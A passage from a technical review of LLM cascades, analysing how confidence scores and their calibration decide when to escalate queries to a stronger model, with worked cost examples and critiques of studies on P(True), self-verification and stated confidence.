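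But the 10,000-dollar figure rests on little data. At that price, one extra wrong answer among the 250 test questions adds 40 dollars to the average cost per question, far more than any difference in the price of the calls. The same Llama model also graded all the answers, though Zellinger and Thomson expect that this had little effect because the grader saw the reference answer. The dollar amounts come from 2025 models and prices, so they are a poor guide to newer pairs, but an engineer can repeat the calculation with current models and prices.

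### UCCI: an accuracy target at the lowest cost

Kotte's UCCI combines a calibrated score with a search for the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy target. In the test, on 75,000 labelled photo searches, a 12-billion-parameter model took the queries escalated from the 4-billion-parameter one. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty u of each answer from its token margins.
2. Use 22,500 calibration queries to turn u into a probability of error.
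3. On another 15,000 queries, find the cheapest threshold that meets the target.
4. Apply that threshold to the remaining 37,500 queries.

The second step uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the error rate doesn't fall as u rises. Suppose four equally large groups of answers, in order of rising u, have error rates of 5%, 20%, 15% and 40%. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both a rate of 17.5%. A new answer gets the error rate of the group its u falls into.

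Calibration reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte measured both values on the same queries used to fit the calibration map, so the error on new queries may be larger. The accuracy target was a micro-F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.847 for the small model alone and 0.932 for the large one. Micro-F1 combines the share of extracted fields that are right with the share of true fields that the model finds. On the same type of chip, the large model took 3.02 times as much processing time as the small one. UCCI met the target with 2.08 times the small model's processing time, a reported saving of 31% compared with the large model.

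That saving depends on a cost formula that leaves something out. Kotte charges 1 for a query that the small model answers and 3.02 for one that goes to the large model. But UCCI can't compute u without running the small model, so an escalated query really costs 1 + 3.02 = 4.02. If e is the share of queries escalated, the reported cost is

1 × (1 − e) + 3.02 × e = 2.08

which gives e = 1.08 ÷ 2.02, or about 53%. Charging for both calls gives 1 + 3.02 × 0.535 = 2.61, so the saving is about 13%. Kotte's costs for other price ratios follow the same formula and give the same escalation rate. The omission matters less when the large model is relatively more expensive. At a ratio of 10, the saving falls from 42% to about 37%.

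Kotte compared UCCI with three other ways of setting a threshold. All of them need the small model's output too, so the same correction applies:

| Method | Reported cost | Implied escalation rate | Cost with both calls | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 | 13% |
| Conformal threshold on u | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 | 8% |
| Threshold in the style of FrugalGPT | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 | 6% |
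| Threshold on token entropy | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 | 2% |

UCCI still ranks first, but the entropy threshold now saves almost nothing. With this pair of models, a cascade that escalates more than 67% of queries costs more than using the large model alone.

Kotte credits the result to calibration and considers calibration the part of the system most worth engineering. This is doubtful, because a threshold sweep uses only the order of the scores. Isotonic regression never reverses that order, although it can create ties, such as the two pooled groups above. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the same point about models that may decline to answer, and *proxymate* (2026) proves that AUROC also stays the same under any map that preserves order and creates no ties. Every threshold on UCCI's error probability therefore corresponds to a threshold on u, which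 a sweep over u on the same 15,000 queries could have found.

The conformal method in the table used u directly and cost more, but it also escalated about five percentage points more queries. Going from 53% to 100% escalation adds only 0.022 to micro-F1, so five points would add roughly 0.002, too little to show after rounding to 0.91. The two methods probably just set their thresholds at different points on the same ranking. Calibration does give the engineer a probability to put into the cost rule, so if the price of an error changes, the threshold can be recalculated with one line of arithmetic.

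Kotte's proof that a threshold is optimal assumes that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. That was nearly true here, where the large model's micro-F1 was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries.

### When the stronger model struggles with the same queries

In other workloads, q varies a great deal from query to query. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule escalates a query x when

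q(x) − p(x) > c

where p(x) and q(x) are the two models' chances of being right on that query, and c is the cost of escalating relative to an error. With c = g/L, this is the cost rule again, except that each query now has its own threshold, q(x) − g/L. With g/L at 0.10, three queries might look like this:

| Query | Cheap model, p(x) | Strong model, q(x) | Threshold for this query | Best decision |
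|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Accept |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Escalate |
| C | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Accept |

No single threshold on p gets all three right. A threshold high enough to escalate B also escalates A, where the second call costs money without improving the odds of a correct answer. The cheap model's confidence is enough only if p(x) and p(x) − q(x) rank queries in the same order. This is always true when q is constant and can be true when q varies. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, treating the plain threshold as a special case of a more general rule that also uses estimates, made before the models run, of how well they will do.

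Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence alone fails, and tested each with image classifiers.

**The second model is a specialist.** The first model was trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The second was trained on every dog picture but only a small fraction of the others. Escalating when the first model had low confidence sent the second many non-dog pictures, on which it was often less accurate than the first. The fewer non-dog pictures the second model had been trained on, the more this lowered overall accuracy.

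**The labels are noisy.** The team gave the training images of some classes random labels. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, so calling the second model when the first had low confidence achieved nothing. Language-model tasks with disputed answers may behave similarly. Burleigh's three annotators disagreed on 10% of the grading decisions, and Haiku's average confidence was 0.83 on those and 0.91 on the rest. A confidence threshold therefore escalates disputed decisions more often, even though trained people can't agree on the right answer.

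Both models were trained on data in which some classes were rare, but the test set contained all classes equally often. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so its advantage varied by class, and the first model's confidence predicted that advantage poorly.

With ordinary data and a second model that was good at everything, confidence did about as well as the alternatives.

A small language model can also be the specialist. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read articles on clinical trials and judge whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions. Gemma 4 31B, a general model that cost about eight times as much to run, was right on 87.5%. Li escalated the small model's least confident answers to Gemma and compared the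 result with escalating the same number at random:

| Share escalated | Accuracy, least confident first | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Beyond 20%, choosing by confidence was worse than choosing at random. The small model's confidence score was a good guide to its errors, and its 427 most confident answers were all correct. But Gemma was weakest on the questions that were hard for the small model. Gemma got 63 fewer questions right than the small model over the whole test, and 61 of that difference came from the half where the small model was less confident.

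A weaker second model can still help in some cases. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate judge came first and escalated the items it was least confident about to less accurate judges. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first judge escalated 20 to 30% of items. For another type, escalation made the results worse at every rate tested.

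One remedy is to predict the benefit of escalation directly. The system can't run the strong model on a query without paying for it, but the calibration set already contains both models' answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues labelled each calibration example +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small neural network to predict this label from the first model's output probabilities. Learned rules of this kind beat rules based on the first model's confidence in all three problem settings. In language-model cascades, Bouchard found that training a predictor on the benefit of escalation beat training it on correctness on four of five benchmarks when its inputs were embeddings (numerical summaries of the prompt and answer).

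Such predictors need enough examples of queries where the models differ. Jitkrittum and colleagues' network overfitted in one version of the dog experiment, doing well on its training data and poorly on new images, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. Li also trained a rule to choose which answers to escalate and found no detectable gain over using confidence alone. Gemma had corrected the small model on only 37 of the 1,218 test questions, which left little to gain.

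Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *EpiArb*, looked for a better signal inside the fast model. Some components of their decision model match each possible answer against the text before a later stage combines everything into a verdict. Strong disagreement between these components and the verdict suggests that the later stage has overridden a decisive sentence. They used this disagreement to choose which 20% of queries to send to a slower reasoning model. On 481 test questions built to contain such sentences, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than when they chose by the margin between the top two answers. On three general benchmarks, the two methods tied. The new signal also requires access to the model's internals, which closed models don't offer.

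However, Zhang and colleagues' method for comparing scores works with any model. They take every pair of calibration queries in which escalation would correct one answer but not the other, and count how often the score gives higher priority to the query whose answer escalation wouldn't correct. Their results show why a score shouldn't be judged only on how well it detects errors. On one set of phishing questions, the slower model was 23.7 points less accurate than the fast one, so even a score that found every mistake the fast model made would have sent many of them to a model that couldn't fix them.

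## What happens when a model overrates or underrates its answers?

The cost rule treats a score as the chance that the answer is right. If scores are too high, the cascade accepts answers it should escalate, and if they are too low, it escalates answers it should accept, which adds the cost of unnecessary calls. The cost of either mistake depends on how many answers land on the wrong side of the threshold and how far their true chances of being right are from it.

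### The cost over 1,000 queries

Suppose again that the stronger model is right 90% of the time, calling it costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs 20 cents. Escalating a query then costs 4 cents on average, including the cost of the stronger model's errors, so the threshold is 0.80. The cascade receives 1,000 queries of three kinds.

| Queries | Number | Chance that the cheap answer is right | Cost of accepting them all | Cost of escalating them all |
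|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0.95 | $5 | $20 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.75 | $15 | $12 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.40 | $24 | $8 |

With accurate scores, the cascade accepts the easy answers and escalates the rest, which costs 5 + 12 + 8 = 25 dollars. The next table uses the same answers and threshold but different scores.

| Scores | Easy, medium, hard | Accepted at 0.80 | Wrong answers reaching users | Spent on escalation | Total cost |
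|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95, 0.75, 0.40 | Easy | 75 | $10 | $25 |
| Overrated | 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 | Easy and medium | 120 | $4 | $28 |
| Underrated | 0.78, 0.55, 0.20 | None | 100 | $20 | $40 |
| All equal | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | All | 220 | $0 | $44 |

Overrating costs only 3 dollars here because the medium answers are close to the break-even point, so accepting one loses 1 cent on average. Underrating costs 15 dollars because the cascade escalates 500 easy queries at a loss of 3 cents each. The cascade also returns more wrong answers than it would with accurate scores, because the cheap model is right more often than the stronger one on easy queries.

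Overrating can also be the more expensive fault. If a wrong answer costs 2 dollars, the threshold rises to 0.89, but the overrated medium answers still pass it. The total cost is then 160 dollars with accurate scores, 220 with underrated ones and 244 with overrated ones.

### Which distortions can a new threshold repair?

A threshold of 0.95 for the overrated scores, or 0.70 for the underrated scores, again accepts only the easy answers and brings the cost back to 25 dollars. Trying different thresholds on a calibration set will find these values.

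*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. Let c(s) be the share of answers with score s that are right. If c(s) never falls as s rises, the engineer can set the threshold on the raw score where c(s) reaches the ideal threshold, and miscalibration then doesn't make the decisions worse. Recalibrating the scores and keeping the ideal threshold gives the same decisions.

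If every answer scores 0.95, any threshold either accepts them all, which costs 44 dollars, or escalates them all, which costs 40 dollars, so no threshold does better than escalating everything.

If the scores put only some answers in the wrong order, the cascade may still keep some or all of its savings. Suppose the medium answers score 0.95 and the easy ones 0.75, while the hard ones stay at 0.40. The best threshold now accepts both easy and medium answers, which raises the cost from 25 to 28 dollars. If the medium and hard answers swap scores instead, the cost stays at 25 dollars, because the cascade should escalate both kinds. The order matters only between answers that the cascade should accept and answers that it should escalate. In a related result for accuracy, Bouchard showed that the gain over escalating queries at random splits into two AUROC terms, which depend on how the scores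 rank the queries and not on the scores' absolute size.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, separate the two kinds of damage by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if every score equaled the answer's true chance of being right. Hidden information is the variation in those true chances among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the squared gap between a score and the accuracy of the answers that receive it. Rescaling the scores can reduce only the mapping error.

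For the constant score of 0.95, the three parts are 0.128, 0.044 and 0.029. The cheap model is right on 78% of the 1,000 queries, so changing every score to 0.78 removes the third part and brings ECE to zero. At a threshold of 0.80, the cascade then escalates every query, and the cost falls from 44 dollars to 40. The remaining 15 dollars of excess cost come from the hidden information. The hidden part is zero for the overrated scores because each kind of query still has its own score.

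When a model's confidence score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, telling them apart takes another signal. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet a system that could recognize questions about time units would find every mistake.

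Nearly constant scores also occur in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, asked Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to solve school maths problems and state its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model was so confident that the cascade sent no problems to the larger model, and accuracy stayed at 14.9%, compared with the 52.9% the larger model would have scored. With one worked example, the cascade escalated 70% of the problems and reached 42.9%. Escalating 70% at random would have given about 40%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model more often rather than from choosing the right problems to escalate.

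*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a model with 600 million parameters that output a confidence of 1.0 while failing nearly half the time. A different training method lowered its average confidence to about 0.3, with an accuracy of about 58%. The model then underrated its answers, though the paper calls the lower score faithful and "actionable". Whether a cascade could use the new scores depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, which an average can't show.

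### Does the repaired threshold keep working?

A threshold that corrects for how much a model overrates or underrates its answers on one kind of query can be wrong for another kind. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) chose thresholds on school science questions so that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong, then applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

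Shen next rescaled the stated confidences separately for each task. This brought Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but the system then accepted only 35% of its answers, down from 99%. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519, close to guessing, compared with 0.640 for Gemma. Rescaling could do little for Llama because its confidences barely ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

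Rescaling can also make different confidence values equal, which removes some of the ranking among answers. Across 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. A cascade that uses these scores has fewer thresholds to choose from. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, kept all the values distinct.

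Replacing the model has a similar effect to changing the task. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models used to decide when an assistant should offer help. The highest threshold needed to keep false alarms at 2% was more than three times the lowest. In the worst case, running a model at another model's threshold lowered its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 28 points. The model with the best ranking also had the worst calibration, so an engineer who switched to it but kept the old threshold could have lost most of the benefit.

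### What the operator can see

In the 1,000-query example, overrating cuts spending on escalation from 10 dollars to 4, but the total cost rises from 25 dollars to 28 because of 45 additional wrong answers. The cascade's records don't mark these answers as wrong, so an operator who looks only at the bill would think the cascade had improved.

Underrating doubles the escalation bill to 20 dollars. It also leaves evidence in the logs, which hold both models' answers to every escalated query. If the stronger model's answers often match the cheap model's, the operator can see that many of the calls were unnecessary, whereas accepted queries have no second answer to compare.

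*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies learning under this restriction. Its system learns the correct label only when it declines to answer, because reliable labels come from the more resource-intensive process. A cascade that adjusts its threshold during use faces the same problem, since it gets evidence only about the answers it rejects.

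A second model used as a judge can leave the same gap. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini check a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to school maths problems, without access to the correct answers. The system replaced the rejected answers and repeatedly trained the small model on the replacements. The error rate measured by the judge stayed near 3% of delivered answers, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The repeated training made the small model worse, but the true rate was still about 13% without it, so the gap was large even without that deterioration. The experiment used one training run, and its error rates may not carry over to newer models.

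An operator can detect overrating directly by checking a random sample of accepted answers. In the example, a sample of 200 should contain about 10 errors (5%) if the model's scores are accurate and about 25 (12.5%) if the model overrates its answers. The stronger model could check the sample for $4, but its own errors would add false alarms and hide some real mistakes.

### Three grading cascades

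The Khan Academy study allows a comparison between a small model that underrates its answers and one whose scores barely vary. For each of three model families, Burleigh paired a small model with a large one. Each small model wrote a short reason before giving its verdict and confidence. All six models graded all 2,100 decisions, and each cascade's target was a kappa within 0.02 of its large model's.

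| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's AUROC | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa: small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa: cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa: large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cascade cost per 1,000 decisions | $2.30 | $3.50 | $1.10 |
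| Saving over the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 nano underrated its answers, with an average confidence of about 0.82 when 88% of them were right. Burleigh connects this with the high escalation rate, but that explanation is doubtful because the study chose its thresholds by search. If the model had scored every answer 0.06 higher, the search would have settled on a threshold of 0.86 and escalated the same decisions. The size of the gap to the large model explains the rate better. To meet the target, the GPT cascade had to raise kappa by 0.073 over the small model alone, whereas the Claude cascade had to raise it by only 0.016. Nano's scores also ranked its answers less well than Claude Haiku's did.

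The Gemini cascade missed the target, with a kappa 0.026 below the large model's (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's low scores did help identify difficult decisions, since the small model's kappa was 0.250 on the 263 decisions that the cascade escalated and 0.828 on the rest. But with only three confidence values, the cascade could pick out one such group and had no useful way to find the remaining errors.

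The Gemini cascade failed only relative to Gemini's own large model. It had a higher kappa than the GPT cascade and cost about a third as much, even though the GPT cascade met its target. An engineer free to choose from all three families would prefer the Gemini cascade to the GPT one, although the Claude cascade agreed best with the human graders.

Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same decisions used to evaluate them. In the check on held-out fifths of the data, this had little effect on any of the three cascades. Average kappa differed from the original by no more than 0.002 for any pair, and the thresholds for the GPT and Gemini pairs never changed. Results for single fifths were much less stable, with standard deviations between 0.029 and 0.048, above the 0.02 that the target allows. The held-out decisions also came from the same four maths problems, so the check gives little evidence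 of how the thresholds would do on new problems.

### A limit on the cost of inaccurate scores

Shaikh proves a limit on how much inaccurate scores can cost. Let s be the score and p the true chance that the answer is right, given everything the system has observed. If the threshold is at q − g/L, then

excess cost per query ≤ L × average of |p − s|

The proof has three steps:

1. The score changes the decision only if p and s are on opposite sides of the threshold.
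2. A wrong decision about a finished answer costs L × |p − threshold| more than the right one.
3. The threshold lies between p and s, so its distance from p can't exceed |p − s|.

In the 1,000-query example, the overrated scores differ from the true chances by 0.125 on average. The limit is 0.125 × 20 = 2.5 cents per query, or 25 dollars in total, while the actual excess was 3 dollars. For the underrated scores, the limit is 37 dollars and the actual excess was 15 dollars. The limit is loose because it includes gaps that change no decision, such as a score of 0.70 for a hard answer whose true chance is 0.40.

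The formula applies only at the break-even threshold. Shaikh claimed it for every threshold in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that claim in the August 2026 version and gave a counterexample. The same problem arises with the costs used here if an engineer sets the threshold at 0.50 and an answer with a true chance of 0.49 of being correct gets a score of 0.51. The cascade accepts the answer at an expected cost of 10.2 cents, when escalating would have cost 4 cents. The excess is 6.2 cents, although L × |p − s| is only 0.4 cents.

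ECE can't replace the average of |p − s| in this limit. The constant score of 0.78 has an ECE of zero, but it differs from the true chances by 0.17 on average, and the cascade loses 15 dollars. Shaikh therefore recommends fitting scores to minimize the Brier score, which also penalizes scores that hide differences in the true chances.

In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit that does depend on average calibration error. They compare the cascade with the best possible use of the same score, whereas Shaikh compares it with decisions based on the true chances. For the constant score of 0.78, their limit is zero, which is correct because no rule based on that score alone could do better than 40 dollars.

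Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule and that thresholds can't compensate for poor calibration. This is too strong for distortions that keep the scores in the same order, since moving the threshold to 0.95 fully corrected for the overrated scores above. It does hold when wrong answers look just like right ones, which Shaikh simulated by giving some wrong answers the same token signals as correct answers. As the share of wrong answers with these signals rose from 0% to 30%, the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, even as accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

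### Shaikh's test on real models

Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 short Python programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B attempted each task first, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B took the escalated tasks. A logistic regression estimated the small model's chance of success from running averages of three measures: the uncertainty (entropy) of its next-token probabilities, the log-probability of the tokens it wrote, and the margin between its top two tokens. The system could escalate a task as soon as the estimate fell below a threshold, without waiting for the small model to finish.

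Before the test, Shaikh had published three predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Escalating partway through beats both a router and a cascade that waits for the full answer, at equal cost | Supported against the cascade; Shaikh reports no comparison with a router |
| The estimate separates successes from failures better as the answer gets longer | Supported: AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with small interruptions |
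| The advantage in accuracy shrinks as calibration gets worse | Not tested |

At about 75% accuracy, early escalation used 30% fewer generated tokens than waiting for complete answers. It also used slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, which solved 62.3% of the tasks. That comparison makes the cascade look more efficient than it is, because Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, although a token from the 7B model takes several times as much computation as one from the small model. The test used only one pair of models and one benchmark.

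The results contradict the assumption that q is the same for every query. The large model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the small model failed, so it must have solved about 96% of the tasks that the small model solved. Even with perfect scores, the cascade's accuracy could have reached only 83.3%, because both models failed 43 of the tasks.

The untested prediction bears most directly on the limit. Testing it would require making the scores less accurate and measuring how much of the cascade's advantage disappears. Shaikh tuned the threshold in this experiment, and stretching all the scores without changing their order would leave a tuned cascade's decisions the same. The test would therefore have to mix up how the scores rank right and wrong answers.

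## How well do these scores track whether the answer is right?

Since 2022, researchers have measured the discrimination and calibration of language models' scores, and models often do well on one and badly on the other.

### P(True) in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested P(True) on four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not been further trained as chatbots.

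The team started with answers that the models hadn't written. They paired each multiple-choice question with either the correct option or a random wrong one and asked the models whether the pairing was true or false. The largest model's probabilities were well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The models then had the harder task of judging their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and a story-completion test. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they mostly corrected the size of the scores rather than their order. The examples also came from the same test as the question, so an engineer copying the method would need labelled queries of the kind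 the cascade handles.

The model judged short answers better when it first saw five of its own sampled answers to the question. This helped less with programs and worked maths solutions. Larger models were generally better at judging their own work. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall.

A brief test on chatbots made from these models gave less favourable results. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer, the probabilities for multiple-choice answers looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5 and so makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed this on three tests. The same kind of correction would change the calibration of a True/False verdict but not its AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues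 warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature setting can undo, and most models in today's cascades have had much more of this training.

### Is the second call worth paying for?

Phalod compared self-verification with scores that need no second call to the model, using five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA. For each question, Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's answer. The same model then judged that answer true or false.

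The table gives the AUROC of three scores. For each benchmark, the scores in the first two columns rate the same answers, while the summed log-probability rates the options it ranks highest.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-verification | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
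| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-verification took one extra call and had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the average log-probability. The average was close to guessing for all five models on this benchmark, so almost any informative score would have beaten it. The summed log-probability comes from the same pass as the average, and self-verification beat it by 0.13 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.33 over the average. On TruthfulQA, self-verification beat the average (0.667 against 0.593) but lost to the sum (0.742), so an engineer who compared it only with the average would have added a second call and got a worse score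 than the sum.

A cascade accepts answers only from the top of the ranking, and there the differences can be much larger than AUROC suggests. This table shows how many of Qwen-7B's answers a threshold could accept while keeping the share of wrong ones within a limit:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers allowed | Average | Sum | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10% | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% |
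| ARC-Challenge | 20% | 2.6% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 20% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the second call helps under the strict limit but not under the loose one. On TruthfulQA, it doesn't help under either limit, because too many wrong answers were at the very top of the ranking.

Calibration often worsened as ranking improved. As Qwen-7B's AUROC on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.555 to 0.886, its ECE worsened from 0.166 to 0.239. On TruthfulQA, its ECE worsened from 0.123 to 0.351. A threshold chosen on labelled data could still use the better ranking, but one taken directly from the cost rule would be badly wrong. Phi-2 was an exception and improved on both measures.

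The DeepSeek model got worse on both benchmarks, although on ARC-Challenge the 95% interval for the change just includes zero. This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, while Phalod's method reads the probabilities immediately. The model got only 27.8% of the ARC questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. TinyLlama did no better on ARC, and on TruthfulQA its self-verification usually scored wrong answers higher than right ones (AUROC 0.363).

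The best result in the study may also overstate how well self-verification would work in a cascade, where the model has to judge answers it really gave. Qwen-7B got 60.2% of the ARC questions right when its answer was taken to be the option with the highest average log-probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five small models replied with the letter of an option, and all five averaged at least 70.5% on ARC-Challenge, including a Qwen model of the same generation and size. Some of the errors in Phalod's test therefore probably came from the selection rule, and in those cases the model rejected an answer it would not have given if asked directly.

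### Stated confidence in frontier models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that no model can have trained on them. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were precise calculations, a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and a quarter were unknowable. One of the unknowable ones asked for the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and went through the whole set three times.

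The last column of the table, added for comparison, is the Brier score a model would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
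| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their measure of calibration and put Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro level at the top. The two models got there differently. Gemini answered more questions correctly, which lowers the Brier score by itself. Opus's confidences improved on the constant by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040, so Opus's scores carried more information about which answers were right, and that is what a cascade pays for.

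Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched the constant. Its confidences gave some information about which answers were more likely to be right, but its overall miscalibration cancelled the benefit. Rescaling could recover part of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is harder to correct because nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to accuracy. It caused trouble in the Khan Academy grading cascades for a similar reason.

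More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but high effort brought no further gain. Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same generation, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and Nano (0.133) beat the full GPT-5 when it ran at low effort, so a small model that reasons more can match or beat a larger one that reasons less. Newer models weren't always better either. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, scored worst of all 15.

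On unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the value the prompt gave for a random guess among four options. They were right considerably more often than that, so they were underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most settings. In a cascade, though, a score of 25% sends the query to the stronger model, which also lacks the information needed to know the answer, so the system pays for a second guess.

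The mixture of questions also makes ranking easier than it would be in many workloads. A model can improve its ranking considerably just by giving low scores to unknowable questions, whereas a cascade for school grading, for example, has to separate right answers from wrong ones among similar queries.

Frontier models can still be badly overconfident when they look up facts in documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance documents. Each answer required linking several facts. In the "clean" condition the models received only the relevant documents, and in the "buried" condition they had to search the whole collection. Every model attempted each question three times per condition and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable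 5, both since superseded, the answers with a confidence of 90 or more came out like this:

| Model | Condition | Answers at 90 or more | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Clean | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Buried | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

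GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by 16 to 17 points. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated at the top of its scale in the clean condition and about 5 points overconfident in the buried condition.

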